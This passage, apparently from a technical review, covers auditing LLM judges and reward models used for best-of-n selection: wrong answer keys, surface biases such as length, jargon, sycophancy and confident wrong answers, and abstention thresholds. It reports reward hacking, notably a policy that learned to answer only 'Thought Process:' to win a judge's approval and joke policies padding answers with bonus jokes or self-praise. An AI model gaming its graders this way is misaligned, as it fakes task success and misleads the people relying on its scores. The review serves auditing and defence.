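Wrong answer keys could produce the same pattern. Suppose the key lists B but the right answer is C. A good policy will mostly answer C, so its recorded accuracy will be low, and a good judge will rank C above B and earn a rank AUC below 0.5. Such errors are common in at least one of the benchmarks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam and could confirm only 668 as they stood. They revised another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On items where they had corrected the question or the answer, models gained 30 to 40 percentage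 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Ji and colleagues used the official keys for the multiple-choice part, so key errors may account for some of the higher halfway point there.

An auditor can look for these errors with little effort by checking the key wherever almost no answer matches it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Manual review found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question. The key is especially suspect when most answers in a pool agree on the same "wrong" option.

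Reading a sample of the correct answers that the judge ranked low can reveal lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the argument is bad. Ranking these low is an error if the system only needs the right option, but it may be desirable when training a policy to reason well.

### A judge that recognises bad prompts

Much of a scorer's apparent accuracy comes from distinguishing between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious candidates, three from versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random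 choice.

Differences between prompts explain the gap. Besides the 81% of the variance in the reference labels noted earlier, they accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, which leaves 19% and 26% within prompts. From these figures one can estimate how much of the overall correlation comes from comparing answers to the same prompt:

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have good answers. A judge that was just as good at identifying those prompts but couldn't choose among the candidates for each one would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41, which many developers would consider respectable.

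Extending Landesberg's example of four candidates, with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, shows how a judge's scores can correlate strongly with quality overall but fail to rank the candidates for each prompt. Suppose a second prompt has candidates with qualities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and the judge gives 85 to every answer to the first prompt and 20 to every answer to the second. The scores have a correlation of 0.96 with quality, but all the candidates within each prompt are tied, so the system picks at random and recovery is zero. If the judge then gives one extra mark to the third candidate for the second prompt, the overall correlation hardly changes, but the system returns an answer worth 0.09 to that prompt, compared with an average of about 0.14 for a random pick. Recovery on that prompt is minus 33%.

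Recalibrating the scores does not fix this, because any adjustment that preserves their order leaves the same answer on top. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery did not improve.

The five judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, differed widely:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
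|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The strongest judge was far better than the one in the main experiment, so weak selection is not inevitable. All five judges still had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain in this setting requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and recovering three quarters requires 0.76.

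These results come mostly from pools that mix several models or system prompts, while best-of-n usually samples one model repeatedly. In a pilot that sampled one model repeatedly, with GPT-4.1-mini judging, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the low recovery may be partly chance. The gap between overall and within-prompt accuracy shrinks when answers to the same prompt differ a lot. On a set of maths problems where 70% of the variance in correctness was within prompts, the overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

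### Comparing answers in pairs

The GPT-5 judge gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs within a prompt. Landesberg therefore tested whether direct comparison would reveal preferences that didn't show up in separate scores. On 7,000 pairs, the same judge scored each answer separately and then compared the two side by side. Comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among pairs that had tied on separate scores although their reference labels differed, the judge almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy on comparisons was 66.3% where the labels were close and 94.1% where they were far apart. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one.

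Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports a less encouraging result. For each of 29 tasks, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that task. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the tasks and reached 56% on one of them. When the judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's scores showed a statistically significant difference overall. The judges often picked a winner between answers they scored almost equally, even though the prompt allowed them to declare a tie.

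Landesberg counted how often comparisons agreed with reference labels, mostly on pairs of unequal quality. Yagubyan had no reference labels and chose pairs of similarly good answers, both averaging above 9 out of 10. If two answers are equally good, there is no right verdict, so a verdict that flips is not an error. The two results are compatible if accuracy falls towards 50% as the difference in quality disappears, and Landesberg's 66.3% on small gaps suggests that it does.

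Pairwise judging is therefore most useful when the answers in a pool really differ but the judge's separate scores are too coarse to show it. In the four-candidate example, a judge that gives every answer the same score might well prefer the 0.90 answer in direct comparisons. In a uniformly poor pool, Yagubyan's result is probably the better guide, since pairwise judging will produce winners whose lead means little. This is an inference, because Yagubyan tested only good answers, but how similar the answers are matters more here than how good they are.

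For pools larger than two, the evidence is mixed on whether comparing answers in pairs works better than scoring them separately. Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs in pools of four. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for pairwise comparisons and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the 79.8% is so far above the same judge's 21.0% on the main benchmark that the absolute levels deserve little trust. In a separate analysis of 3,741 prompts, pairwise comparisons did better, raising recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

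Repeating a comparison makes the judge's verdict steadier. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 11 comparisons matches the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time on average, though the least stable tasks need more. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Repeated scoring can also raise accuracy. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, improved judges' accuracy on a reward model benchmark by averaging several scores and adding task-specific criteria. But the gain may be small. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, while accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

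A judge that always prefers the longer answer will choose the same one in either order, even when it is the worse answer. An audit should therefore score each answer on its own and also run pairwise judging on the same labelled pools, showing each pair in both orders. It should report results separately for pairs with equal and unequal labels. Accuracy is the main measure for pairs with unequal labels. When the labels are equal, a judge that chooses the same answer in both orders is responding either to quality that the labels missed or to a surface feature.

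## Surface features that raise scores without raising quality

Once an audit has found that a scorer consistently rates one of two equally good answers higher, the auditor needs to find out which feature is responsible. One way is to change a single property of a finished answer and compare the scores. This takes little effort and shows which properties raise the score, but not whether a policy would ever learn to write that way. The other way is to train a policy against the scorer and read its answers. This reveals shortcuts that a policy can learn, though a single run usually reveals only one or two. Together, these approaches have identified the features below, each listed with an edit that tests for it.

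| Feature | Edit that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Length | Pad the answer without adding information |
| Lists | Turn prose into bullet points |
| Jargon | Replace plain words with technical ones |
| Vagueness | Replace one detailed point with many general ones |
| Agreement | Endorse the user's opinion, or the user's wrong answer |
| Confidence | Remove "I'm not sure" from a wrong answer |
| Position | Change the order of the options |
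| Literary vocabulary | Insert dramatic words until the text stops making sense |
| Empty openers | Submit "Thought process:" as the whole answer |
| Extras | Add a second punchline, or more words from the prompt |

### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested the first five features with pairs of edited answers, using 100 queries for each feature. GPT-4o answered each query, then rewrote its answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by adding jargon. It then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. The scorers compared only the two rewrites, not the original answer, so any accidental effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote was the human preference.

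The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin flip. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. The three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had a different weakness, preferring the answer that agreed with the user roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

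Lists are a special case because people like them nearly as much as the reward models do. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with people only about 15% of the time. Judged by human preference, favouring lists is not an error. It could still be an error if true quality means usefulness and people choose lists because they look organised.

The human votes are noisier than the reported agreement rates suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the rate cannot fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, which means that only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, so some of the disagreement over length is probably chance. For vagueness about 57% were unanimous, but the voters were the paper's own authors. The published example of a vague answer is also laid out as a series of labelled topics, while the detailed answer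 is prose, so a liking for lists may account for part of the apparent liking for vagueness.

Part of the explanation is in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people preferred a list to a non-list 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon to one without it 54.4% of the time. Training seems to have exaggerated these small preferences. On the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

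Bharadwaj and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by fine-tuning the reward models on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, in which the worse answer had the feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It fell by only 3 for length and rose slightly for lists and agreement, and none of these three changes was statistically significant. This fix also requires the developer to know the feature in advance, unlike more general measures such as rounding scores into coarse grades.

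GPT-4o wrote these answers in reply to ordinary queries, so they did not come from a pool of poor answers. But the pairs resemble such a pool in that their answers differ little in quality, because the editing aims to keep the content constant. Whether these features affect scores even more when the content is bad remains untested.

### Wrong answers that sound certain

Pairs in which both answers are wrong come closer to a pool where every answer is poor. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared direct wrong answers to questions with known solutions against the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models scored the direct version significantly higher. When every answer in a pool is wrong, a reward model like these will tend to select one without a warning that it may be wrong, though the warning would be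 more useful to the reader. Adding the same phrase to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

A bias can also reverse. On school maths problems, Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers of about 184 words with correct answers of about 171 words, and then with padded versions of the correct answers that averaged 477 words. An older reward model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred the wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. An auditor who checks only whether longer answers score higher would miss this bias against length.

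The study found three other biases:

- Accuracy varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct option in a list.
- When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the reward model preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.
- Scores were weakly correlated with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. This probably matters most in pools that mix answers from several models.

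Fein and colleagues sort these biases by how well a simple repair works on them. They average a reward model's internal activations over answers with a feature and over answers without it, then subtract the direction between the two averages from the activations of each new answer before the model computes its score. This reduces the low-complexity biases, which are length, uncertainty and position, in most of the models tested. It does not fix the high-complexity biases, which are agreement with the user and sensitivity to model style. For example, removing the direction for agreement made the reward model less likely to favor answers that agreed with the user, whether the user was wrong or right.

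An auditor can use the distinction to separate biases that a developer can patch in an existing scorer from those that probably require new training data or a different scorer. But a successful patch may change little. On held-out maths problems with 64 candidates each, the length repair cut the average within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007 (ignoring sign), but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length had little influence on those choices even before the repair, so this correlation is worth measuring before repairing anything.

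### Scoring a solution without its question

A reward model's ranking of answers can also depend little on what the user asked. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, gave maths reward models altered inputs and measured how much the scores changed. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Deleting parts of the solution or pairing it with a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question had the largest effect, especially on school arithmetic.

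The reward model selected answers almost as well without the question. Over four test sets, best-of-16 selection raised the policy's accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%, a gain of 2.1 points, when the reward model was given the question. Without the question, accuracy rose to 66.1%, a gain of 1.7 points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, but the results support a weaker version of this claim. The reward models did use the question, since they reacted when it contradicted the solution. Deleting the question also removes little information when the worked solution restates the problem, as it tends to do. On two of the test sets, the policy already answered 83% and 96% of the problems correctly, which left little room for selection methods to differ.

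If every candidate misreads a problem, a scorer that checks coherence will favour the most coherent misreading. Strong policies may be especially likely to produce such misreadings, since Zhou and colleagues found that their mistakes tend to be coherent. An auditor can test for this problem by scoring each pool with and without the prompt. If the ranking hardly changes and the answers don't restate the task, the scorer is probably not checking whether the answers address it.

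### Literary nonsense

Judges of creative writing have no answer key, and vocabulary alone can sway them. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality, The Star reported in March 2026 (*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*). He started with three deliberately plain sentences about a man who walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times.

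The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain text, even with reasoning on. They gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Outside literature, when Heilig added nonsense to an argument, the models' assessment of it also changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

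The Star gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The texts do all seem poor, since the original is three flat sentences and the altered versions barely make sense. But the article mentions no human ratings of the same texts, and some readers might prefer strange prose to dull prose. Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved, accepted that such phrases can bypass a model's judgment but doubted that people are very different. If he is right, people checking the selected answers would not always notice the problem.

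Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed that GPT's responses described some of the test phrases as a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. A scorer that passes a published test may have learned its examples, so an auditor who repeats the test should write new ones.

### A policy that stopped answering

Editing a text to add a feature can show that a scorer would reward it, but not that a policy would find it during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which a policy found such a feature without help. Nobody had planted a bias in the judge, and the discovery was accidental.

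The policy, a pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions with four sampled answers each. The judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its task was easier than most judges' because it received the correct answer along with the question and the policy's response. Its instructions were to reply YES if the final answers matched and NO if the response was unclear or incomplete.

During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:" and another 3% were just "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. Zhao and colleagues also name "Solution" as one of the run's openers, but don't list it among the finished policy's responses. The policy moved far from the starting model despite a small KL penalty for doing so.

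To test how common the weakness was, they submitted ten empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Since none contains an answer, every YES is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any one response on any one set.

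| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a reason to test a current judge but don't predict how it will perform. Larger judges were not always safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined low false-positive rates with good accuracy, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. This explanation fits the effect of removing the question from the judge's prompt,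 which cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help, and it raised the smaller Qwen judge's overall false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The main fix was extra training data. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually states a plan without solving anything. They labelled all of these sentences NO and added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. Master-RM-7B, the judge trained on the combined set, almost never accepted the ten test responses, none of which appeared in the added data, and it agreed with human graders about as well as before.

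However, Multi-sub RM achieved most of the improvement over an ordinary judge without those 20,000 examples. It started from the same model and trained only on the original 160,000 answers, and its average rate was already down to 1.1%. The added examples mainly removed the remaining weaknesses. The tests also used fixed responses, so they don't show whether a policy trained against the repaired judge would find a different way to exploit it.

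The candidate answers were probably not all poor when the policy began to collapse. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many questions the starting model could answer, but a 7-billion-parameter model would probably have got a fair number right. Even so, the shortcut raises the reward most where the answers are worst. Suppose the judge accepts an opener 90% of the time on any question. If it accepts 85% of the policy's genuine attempts at an easy question, switching to the opener raises the average reward by 0.05. On a hard question where it accepts 10% of genuine attempts, the opener raises it by 0.80. The assumption of a constant acceptance rate is roughly realistic, since the judge accepted "Thought process:" on 91% of school arithmetic questions and 82% of olympiad-level problems. Hard questions therefore probably created most of the incentive to use the shortcut, which then spread to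 questions that the policy could have answered.

### Training a model to be funny

Jokes are a harder case because they have no reference answer. In 2025, a developer used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In the first version of the prompt, GPT-4.1 was told to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B learned to repeat well-known jokes.

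The developer then wrote a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. The score rose steadily, and the policy's jokes became absurd. The policy also began adding "bonus jokes" after the main one, which the judge rewarded. One joke with an extra line about a tiny alien spaceship received 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, scores the developer thought were undeserved.

In a third prompt, the developer asked the judge for a single humour score that took originality into account. Scores rose again, and the best jokes reached 9 out of 10. One of the top two involved a timeshare in hell. Worried that GPT-4.1 overrated jokes about people being cheated by the devil, the developer resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. This time the highest-scoring joke was a long story about a cat and a laser pointer. It included wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice forming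 a union, and ended with a LinkedIn message sent by mistake.

Changing the judge's prompt afterwards had mixed results. The developer found no wording that reliably brought OpenAI models' ratings of these jokes below 7 or 8 out of 10, even after adding that non-sequiturs aren't funny. Claude 3.7 first gave the cat joke a 6, then a 3 with an accurate criticism when the prompt explained that it would see many jokes, some good and some bad. In another attempt it called the joke disjointed but still gave it a 7. These were single trials, so they show only that a judge's rating can depend heavily on the prompt.

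A reversed version of the experiment rewarded the policy for being unfunny. A policy that started from Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning wrote a question about a coffee bean followed by a long string of garbled characters. It then explained why the joke was predictable and overused, citing a knock-knock structure that the joke did not have. The judge, o4-mini, gave the response 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. The explanation may have helped raise the score. The policy trained by Liu and colleagues similarly added a note praising its own refusals.

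The joke pools may not have been uniformly poor. The developer started out believing that language models write bad jokes, but nobody collected human ratings before or after training. The policy also began by repeating classic jokes, which people have presumably found funny. Once the rubric penalised familiar jokes, only the model's own attempts at originality could count as good answers, so the change may have turned a mixed pool into a poor one. Without ratings, the evidence for reward hacking is the developer's own reading of the jokes, though the cat story makes that reading easy to believe.

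Greenblatt (2025), in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, describes a partial repeat that produced different-looking jokes. It trained o4-mini to write short jokes about 300 topics related to AI, with a reward that multiplied a humour score by a score for relevance to the topic. The policy filled its jokes with terms from the topic. One about machine ethics listed six ethical frameworks before ending with a unionised toaster. Greenblatt attributes the lists to the relevance score. Because the scores are multiplied, adding topic terms can raise the reward even if it makes a joke less funny. A joke with 5 for humour and 10 for relevance earns 50 points, while a funnier one with 6 and 8 earns 48. However, the reward rose only slightly and the run had not finished, so some of this style may have come from the starting model or the prompt.

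Another developer tried to block the obvious shortcuts in advance. The model card for *jokegen2-1t-rl*, a version of the large open model Kimi-K2-Thinking trained on comedy rubrics, describes a rule against signalling laughter, explaining the joke, hedging and using phrases typical of AI writing. The developer expected that without this rule, the model would add something like "lmao" to every joke. Such a rule can only cover tricks that someone has already thought of.

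## Choosing a selection rule when every candidate may be bad

Anyone who runs best-of-n should therefore assume that some bad answers will score too highly. The selection rule determines how much damage they do. The rule's designer has to decide how many answers to draw, whether the system may return none of them, whether small score differences count, and what the score can override.

### How many answers to draw

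The simplest case is a pass/fail checker, such as a set of unit tests. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The system returns an answer that passes, or nothing if none does. Each sample is correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p), so the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

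p / (p + f(1 − p))

This expression does not depend on the number of samples. If one sample passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p), at least one of n samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, so the system's accuracy approaches the expression above but cannot exceed it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula and extends it to checkers that reject some correct answers.

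The table compares a weak policy (p = 10%) with a strong one (p = 60%) when the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers.

| Samples | Weak: returns correct | Weak: returns wrong | Strong: returns correct | Strong: returns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 60% | 4% |
| 4 | 30% | 27% | 92% | 6% |
| 16 | 51% | 46% | 94% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 53% | 47% | 94% | 6% |

The weak policy never gets past 53%, which is less than the strong policy achieves with a single unchecked answer. On a question the weak policy can never answer correctly, the maximum is zero. The system then returns a wrong answer 10% of the time with one sample and 81% of the time with 16, so extra samples only make it more likely to give a wrong answer instead of no answer.

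In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original unit tests of two sets of short Python tasks as the checker and much larger test sets as the standard of correctness. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. The weaker a model was, the higher the share of its accepted programs that failed the larger tests, and many models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

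Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in the comparison, even with free computation. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Their simplified model shows why later attempts are riskier. With figures measured for Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at one succeeds 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and each attempt succeeds 13% of the time. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt produces an accepted correct program 56% of the time and an accepted wrong one 11% of the time. Most easy tasks are solved on the first attempt, so a task that reaches a third has a 97% chance of being hard. That third attempt is more likely to produce an accepted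 wrong program (21%) than an accepted correct one (15%). If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

A checker's ceiling for one policy does not apply to another, because f changes too. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the 2024 result, because weak models write few wrong programs that pass but even fewer correct ones. In the worked example, raising f to 30% for the strong policy would lower its ceiling from 94% to 83%.

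Best-of-n with numerical scores also has an accuracy ceiling. As n grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers at the top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the share among all acceptable answers. In Iyengar's comparison, picking the answer scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weaker scorers, was right 86% to 93% of the time on a set of competition maths problems, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than selection with a single judge call.

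Solutions with faulty reasoning can still match an answer key. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, applied best-of-n to 90 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, with pools of up to 256 solutions. People then read the solutions whose final answers matched the key. Some had reached the right number by skipping essential steps, making unjustified assumptions or making errors that cancelled out. Larger pools did not remove these solutions, which were more common on harder problem sets. The study did not include models trained to reason at length, so the rate may differ for current models. An audit that relies on the key will overestimate how often the policy reasons soundly.

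Voting has a different limit, because it picks the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that voting accuracy settles at the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct, usually within a few dozen samples.

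Small pools therefore capture most of the benefit. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by n = 10. Finding the exact peak is rarely worthwhile, because noise creates peaks too, and even the method that needed the fewest answers took 79,133 answers to 100 questions to establish accuracy to within three points at every pool size up to 64. A designer can start with about ten samples and stop there if a labelled pilot shows no clear gain from more, but should use fewer if wrong answers would do serious harm.

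Repeated checking is another way to use the same budget, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. On the competition maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and taking the majority vote of nine judge calls changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, majority voting raised accuracy by 4.8 points at n = 64.

### Whether the system may return nothing

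Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and returning no answer scores 0. An answer with probability q of being correct then has an expected score of q − c(1 − q), so the system should return it only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). For c = 4, the threshold is 80%.

This rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. If they are right only half the time, each one the system returns has an expected value of 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5, and the system would do better to stay silent. Reward model scores are even less suited to a fixed threshold, because they are not probabilities and vary with both the policy and the prompt. For 16 of 19 reward models, Iyengar found that wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. With a separate threshold for each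 policy, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true of only 9.

A threshold can also withhold too much. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a calibrated filter with a threshold of 0.85 released two answers for a set of 2,000 trivia questions, both correct, and one incorrect answer for a second set of 500 questions. Iyengar tested a threshold of 0.5 on proposed fixes for real software issues. With one attempt per issue, the threshold reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use. That comparison counts withholding a fix as a failure, so the threshold could still be worthwhile if a bad fix does more harm than no fix.

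The threshold should come from labelled candidate pools, including some without a correct answer. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) used 20 development problems, each in two versions, one with the correct answer among three candidates and one without it. It tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the best average accuracy over both versions. One of its rules rejects all three candidates once the model's probability for "none" passes the threshold, even if a candidate has a higher probability.

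Telling a policy when to abstain is a poor substitute for a measured threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when instructed to use a threshold of 10%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow the stated number.

A pairwise judge gives no score to compare with a threshold, but it can be allowed to declare a tie. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) enters eight candidates in a knockout tournament. Several judges vote on each match. Each judge considers one aspect, such as logical soundness, and may state no preference. Guan and Du included this option because two answers can be equally correct or equally incorrect, and forcing a choice would add noise. Every judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, its vote goes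 to one of the answers at random. The answer with more votes advances, and a random draw settles ties, even when every judge abstains.

The tournament did better than voting, a reward model and pass/fail judging in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, but it always returns a winner. If all eight answers are equally bad and the judges treat them as equal, it picks one at random. This avoids favouring surface features, but the user still receives a bad answer without a warning. A system could examine the pool when judges abstain often, though a tie does not show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

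Another option is to make abstention one of the candidates and train the scorer to rank it correctly. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, created training pairs from 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each answerable version of a question came with ten retrieved passages, one of which contained the answer. For the unanswerable versions, the researchers replaced that passage and everything else on its topic with unrelated passages. Four language models then answered every version. When the passages didn't contain the answer, a response that declined to answer ranked above any attempt, even a legally correct one.

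Before such training, most of the models Franzone and colleagues tested ranked answers only slightly better than chance on a general benchmark of this kind. For the 8-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, training improved the ranking of refusals most. The best mix of data raised accuracy on the legal benchmark by as much as 25.6 percentage points. That mix included length-balanced pairs, because they found that length differences between preferred and rejected responses had distorted training. Without balancing, a reward model could learn to prefer short responses instead of justified refusals.

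With a scorer like this, a system could add a standard reply such as "the documents do not answer this question" to every pool, and return it whenever it ranks first. The relative ranking would then also test whether any candidate is good enough to return. Using the same scorer as a training reward is riskier. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites Che and colleagues (2026) as finding that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can produce a policy that always abstains.

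### Whether small score differences should count

Thresholds deal with the level of the scores. A separate problem is that the scorer can separate answers of equal quality, and *Discretizing Reward Models* proposes ignoring differences too small to be meaningful. It measures a reward model in two ways:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε.
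- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other.

The paper's example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", with six correct names and two wrong ones. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to one correct name, Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to another, Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who did not win, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. With a tolerance of 3 points, discriminative ability was 83% and specificity 25%. The scores of the two wrong names also differed by 3.1 points, though neither is a better answer.

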